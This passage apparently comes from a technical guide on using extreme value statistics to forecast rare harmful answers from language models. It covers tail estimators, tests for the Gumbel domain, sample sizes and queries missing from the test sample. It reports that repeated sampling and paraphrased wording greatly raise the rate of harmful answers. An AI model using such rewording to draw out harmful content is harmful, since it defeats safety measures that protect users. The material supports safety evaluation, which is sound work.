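| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answer to 26% of queries, but it could still produce one, since 10,000 clean samples are compatible with a p as high as 0.0003. If the number of queries without a harmful answer followed the power law with a = 0.3, for example, halving it would take about ten times as many attempts.

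The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per query. In the beta model, this reversal can occur if the models differ in the parameter a.

The power law assumes that someone repeats the same query. If each attempt used a fresh query drawn from the whole distribution, the chance of no failure in k attempts would be (1 − E[p])^k, which falls exponentially. For a = 0.5 and b = 50, the chance of no failure in 100 attempts is 37% with fresh queries, compared with 58% when one query is repeated. After 10,000 fresh queries, it is practically zero.

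Rewording a query is somewhere in between. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 queries, and found that paraphrasing could change p by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 10^(−7) to 0.28. In a separate check on 100 queries, they sampled the original wording and the worst paraphrase 100 times each. The original produced a harmful answer for 11% of the queries, and the worst paraphrase for 61%.

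They then used the 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the worst query in unseen data. They randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and the rest to a simulated deployment. They estimated the chance that the highest of n deployment probabilities exceeds a level τ as 1 − F(τ)^n, where F is the observed distribution of probabilities in the evaluation set. They report that the forecasts were reliable at several values of τ.

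Angell and colleagues did not fit any of the three limiting laws, so this tests the formula for the maximum and not a tail assumption. The estimated F equals 1 above the highest evaluation score, so the forecast assigns zero probability to any higher score. But with a random split, the highest of all 7,725 probabilities falls in the deployment set 70% of the time.

The split also makes the deployment queries less new than they seem. For any one of the 309 original queries, the chance that all 25 paraphrases land in the deployment set is about one in 7,500, so almost every query has paraphrases on both sides. Keeping all paraphrases of a query on the same side would test the forecast on requests that the evaluation had not covered.

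## Can a sample of scores reveal its domain?

No sample can determine the domain, because the domain depends on how S behaves near the upper endpoint, beyond the highest score in any sample. A sample can be used to estimate the shape of the tail over the range of scores it covers, but even that estimate has a large error unless the test is much bigger than most safety tests.

### Four estimators of ξ

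The usual estimators use only the k highest scores. Let t be the next highest score, and let y be the amount by which a score exceeds t.

The Hill estimator is the average of log(x/t) over the k scores x above a threshold t. If the tail is exactly a power law, log(x/t) is exponential with mean and standard deviation ξ, so the standard error of the average is ξ/√k.

The moment estimator adds a correction that can be negative. Hüsler and Peng (2008), in *Review of testing issues in extremes*, give its two parts. With M₁ for the average of log(x/t) and M₂ for the average of its square, the estimate is

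M₁ + 1 − 1/(2·(1 − M₁²/M₂)).

For an exact power law M₂ is close to 2M₁², so the correction is close to zero and the Hill estimate remains.

Pickands's estimator applies Oliveira's quantile condition to three scores, with doublings instead of tenfold increases. Writing x_j for the j-th highest score, the estimate is therefore

log((x_(k/4) − x_(k/2))/(x_(k/2) − x_k))/log 2.

Maximum likelihood fits the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. In *Approximations to the Tail Empirical Distribution Function*, Drees, de Haan and Li write the fit as two equations: the average of log(1 + ξy/β) must equal ξ, and the average of 1/(1 + ξy/β) must equal 1/(1 + ξ).

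| Estimator | Values of ξ covered | Changes if we add a constant to every score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | positive | yes | ξ/√k |
| Moment | all | yes | about 1/√k near ξ = 0 |
| Pickands | all | no | about 3.6/√k near ξ = 0 |
| Maximum likelihood | above −1/2 | no | (1 + ξ)/√k |

When the extreme value index is near zero, Pickands's estimator needs about 13 times as many scores as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy. The Hill and moment estimators depend on where zero is placed, which makes them less suitable for logits and reward-model scores, since these have no natural zero point. Maximum likelihood is therefore the best default, although it can fail in small samples. When Drees and colleagues took the 20 highest of 200 Gaussian scores, their software found no solution in 11% of simulations and gave an estimate below −0.499 in 21%.

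### How many scores it takes

The standard error of 1/√k can be derived at β = 1 and ξ = 0, where the excesses are exponential. The derivative of the log-density with respect to ξ is then y²/2 − y, and with respect to β it is y − 1. Their variances are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. If we knew β, each excess would contribute 2 units of information about ξ. Estimating β as well removes 1²/1 = 1 unit, which leaves 1 unit per excess and a standard error of 1/√k.

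For 0.1 to be two standard errors from 0, we need 2/√k = 0.1, so k = 400. If the generalised Pareto formula fits only the top 1% of scores, 400 excesses require 40,000 test queries.

Even that gives only about a 50% chance of rejecting ξ = 0 if ξ is really 0.1, because the estimate falls above 0.1 only about half the time. An 80% chance requires about 800 excesses.

A better test would not help much. *Tests for Extreme Value Distributions* gives an upper limit on the power of any unbiased test of exponential excesses against generalised Pareto ones when the scale is known. (Power is the probability of rejecting a false hypothesis.) For 400 excesses, ξ = 0.1 and a 5% significance level, the limit is 81%. When the scale is unknown, the limit falls to about 52%, by the calculation above.

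### Testing for the Gumbel domain

*Testing Extreme Value Conditions* (Neves and Fraga Alves, 2008) reviews three tests that need no estimate of ξ. All three use the fact that excesses over a high threshold are nearly exponential in the Gumbel domain.

The Greenwood-type statistic G applies de Haan's two-moment criterion to a sample. It is the average squared excess divided by the square of the average excess. For exponential excesses, G is close to 2, with a standard error of 2/√k. For small ξ, G is about 2 + 2ξ, so a test based on G has about the same power as one based on the likelihood estimate of ξ.

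The Hasofer–Wang statistic W, in the form that Neves and Fraga Alves use, satisfies kW = 1/(G − 1), so it contains the same information as G. In their simulations, G was nevertheless better at detecting heavy tails, and W was better at detecting the reversed Weibull domain, where G hardly detected small negative values of ξ. The normal approximation explains the difference. For a 5% test with 100 excesses, it puts the cut-offs for G at 1.61 and 2.39, while the cut-offs for W correspond to G values of 1.72 and 2.64. The W test therefore rejects sooner on the short-tailed side and later on the heavy-tailed side. The two tests would be identical if they used simulated cut-offs with equal error rates on each side.

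The ratio statistic is the largest excess divided by the average excess, minus log k. In the Gumbel domain, it approximately follows the Gumbel law. With 400 excesses, a 5% test accepts the Gumbel domain if the largest excess is between 4.7 and 9.7 times the average. If ξ is 0.1, the test rejects only about a quarter of the time, while the test based on G rejects about half the time. Neves and Fraga Alves still recommend the ratio test as a supplement because it tends to reject a true hypothesis less often than its nominal rate.

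These cut-offs rely on large samples. In *A Computational Approach to Confidence Intervals and Testing for Generalized Pareto Index*, Arendarczyk, Kozubowski and Panorska (2023) developed tests that use the Greenwood statistic G and do not require estimating the parameters. The distribution of G shifts steadily upward as the tail gets heavier, so a tester can simulate it for each ξ and keep the values of ξ compatible with the observed G.

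Neves and Fraga Alves summarise their simulations in words, without giving rejection rates. The next table therefore gives large-sample approximations for a threshold at the one-in-100 level. Its last column shows the number of excesses at which a 5% test based on the likelihood estimate has a 50% chance of rejecting ξ = 0.

| Distribution | Limit ξ | Typical estimate | Excesses for an even chance of rejection |
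|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0 | −0.09 | 470 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 80 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 80 |
| Beta, a = 1, b = 5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 100 |

Rejecting the Gumbel domain is correct for Student-t and beta scores but wrong for Gaussian and lognormal scores, which belong to that domain. More excesses over the same threshold make this wrong rejection more likely.

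### Why a larger sample can be more misleading

The estimates in the table follow the local shape, which for the Gaussian and the lognormal is still far from zero at these levels. Suppose a tester has 40,000 lognormal scores with σ = 1 and uses the highest 400. The likelihood estimate will be around 0.22 with a standard error of 0.06, so a typical 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.34 and excludes the true limit of zero.

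Raising the threshold hardly helps. With a million scores and the threshold at the one-in-1,000 level, the typical estimate is about 0.20 with a standard error of 0.04, so the interval still excludes zero, and by a wider margin relative to its width.

If the tester takes logarithms first, the scores become Gaussian and the typical estimate is −0.09. The same 40,000 queries thus suggest a heavy tail on the original scale and a bounded tail on the log scale, although the limit is zero on both.

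In principle, a tester could tell the lognormal from the Student-t with ν = 4 by raising the threshold, because the lognormal estimate falls and the Student-t estimate rises. But few scores exceed a high threshold, so these changes are hard to measure.

A local estimate can still work for forecasting over a moderate range, as it did in the earlier extrapolations from one in a million to one in a billion.

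Knowing that the score has a ceiling may not help much, because the ceiling can be hard to estimate. Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário (2014), in *A general estimator for the right endpoint*, estimate a finite endpoint without estimating ξ, by adding a weighted average of gaps between high scores to the sample maximum. They also derive a test for the domain from this estimator. But they warn that the estimator converges very slowly if ξ is slightly negative, because the random part of its error shrinks like k^ξ. At ξ = −0.1, multiplying both the sample size and k by 100 reduces that part by only 37%.

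### Testing whether any domain applies

If a test rejects the Gumbel domain, the distribution may belong to another domain or to none. Dietrich, de Haan and Hüsler (2002), in *Testing extreme value conditions*, proposed a test of whether a distribution belongs to any domain. For ξ ≥ 0, a plot of the logarithms of the highest scores against the logarithms of their ranks should be a straight line. The test statistic is a weighted average of the squared distances from that line. A more general version allows for the curve that a negative ξ produces, but its cut-offs depend on ξ, which the tester has to estimate. Hüsler and Li (2006), in *On testing extreme value conditions*, later used simulations to compare this test with that of Drees and colleagues, and corrected a sign error in the original statistic.

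The test by Drees and colleagues compares the observed fraction of scores above each level with the fraction under a fitted generalised Pareto distribution, giving extra weight to the highest levels. It requires ξ above −1/2. They ran it at a nominal error rate of 5% on simulated samples of 1,000 scores from nine distributions. All nine belong to a domain of attraction, so every rejection was an error.

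| Highest scores used, out of 1,000 | Gaussian: rejected | Cauchy: rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| 200 | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| 400 | 30.7% | 34.4% |

The rejections at 400 mean that the generalised Pareto formula does not fit the top 40% of the scores, not that the distributions have no domain. Drees and colleagues accept this reading, and suggest increasing k until the test begins to reject to find how much of the sample the formula fits. On 1,873 high-tide levels from Delfzijl in the Netherlands, the test accepted every k from 29 to 1,465, and the estimate of ξ began to drift downward at about the point where the test statistic began to rise.

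A steady estimate of ξ is not enough to show that the formula fits. Neves and Fraga Alves analysed the lengths of 36,699 files sent over the internet. All three tests of the Gumbel domain rejected it, and the moment estimate stayed near ξ = 1 over a long range of k, as it would for a power law. But two other tests, of whether the data belonged to any domain of attraction at all, taken together pointed to rejection at the 5% level.

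There is no agreed best k for these tests. Hüsler and Peng list the choice of k as an open problem, because the distribution of the test statistic depends on the threshold even when the bias is negligible.

### Kinds of query missing from the sample

Suppose that one query in a million is of a separate, dangerous kind. A sample of 10,000 queries contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − 10^(−6))^10,000 ≈ 1%,

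but a billion deployment queries contain about a thousand.

No test can overcome this, because in 99% of samples the dangerous kind is absent and the scores are exactly what they would be if it did not exist. Its existence can therefore change the probability of any test result by at most one percentage point. A test that rejects 5% of the time without the dangerous kind can reject at most 6% of the time with it, however different the two tails are.

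The sample does limit how common an unseen kind of query can be. A kind with frequency q is absent from m queries with probability (1 − q)^m, which falls below 5% once q is above about 3/m. So if 10,000 queries contain no examples of a kind, we can rule out only frequencies above about 0.03% at the 95% level. A kind with that frequency would appear about 300,000 times in a billion queries.

Finding a one-in-a-million kind of query with 95% probability takes about three million random queries, and collecting 400 of its scores takes about 400 million. A tester who already suspects that the kind exists needs far fewer queries if they write them deliberately, estimate the tail of their scores separately, and estimate their frequency from usage records. The expected count is then the sum of the expected counts for the separate kinds, though this method doesn't help with kinds that nobody has thought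 of.

### A working procedure

A tester who has to forecast failures from a sample can proceed as follows.

1. Plot log S against the score on each plausible scale, such as the logit, the log-probability and the elicitation score ψ. A straight line indicates an exponential tail. A line that flattens indicates a positive local shape, and one that steepens a negative one. Prefer a scale on which the top of the plot is nearly straight, but keep any other scale that fits about as well.
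2. Estimate ξ by maximum likelihood, with a 95% interval, at several thresholds, such as the top 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%. These estimates share data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. If the formula holds throughout, the estimates from the top 200 and the top 100 have a correlation of about 0.7.
3. Test whether the generalised Pareto formula fits above each threshold, and discard thresholds where it does not. Test for ξ = 0 as well, but do not fix ξ at zero because the test fails to reject it.
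4. For every ξ that the interval does not exclude, refit β and calculate the expected number of failures. Report the whole range for each scale that survived the first step.
5. Add a separate limit for unseen kinds of query, 3n/m for m test queries and n deployment queries.

The intervals assume independent scores. If the sample contains many paraphrases of each request, the tester should calculate the intervals by resampling whole groups of paraphrases.

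For example, suppose 10,000 test queries produce 100 scores above t, with an average excess of 1 and an estimated ξ of 0. The standard error of ξ is 0.1, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2. Suppose also that the failure threshold is 10 above t. A billion queries will produce about ten million scores above t. A generalised Pareto distribution has a mean of β/(1 − ξ), so keeping the mean at 1 requires β = 1 − ξ.

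| ξ | β | Expected failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0004 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 454 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | about 5,700 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | about 19,000 |

With 100,000 test queries and the same estimates, the interval would narrow to between about −0.06 and 0.06, and the forecast to between 9 and 2,700 failures. Both ranges assume that the shape stays constant between t and the failure threshold. Repeating the calculation on another scale gives some idea of how much that assumption matters.

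The example also shows the danger of choosing a model by testing. Penalva, Prata Gomes and colleagues recommend testing for the domain first, to pick a suitable estimator. But when ξ is 0.1, a 5% test on 100 excesses fails to reject ξ = 0 about 83% of the time. Someone who then fixed ξ at zero would forecast 454 failures instead of 5,700. Drees and colleagues add that any confidence interval calculated after the data pass a test needs adjusting for the test, and they describe how to find the corrected width by simulation.
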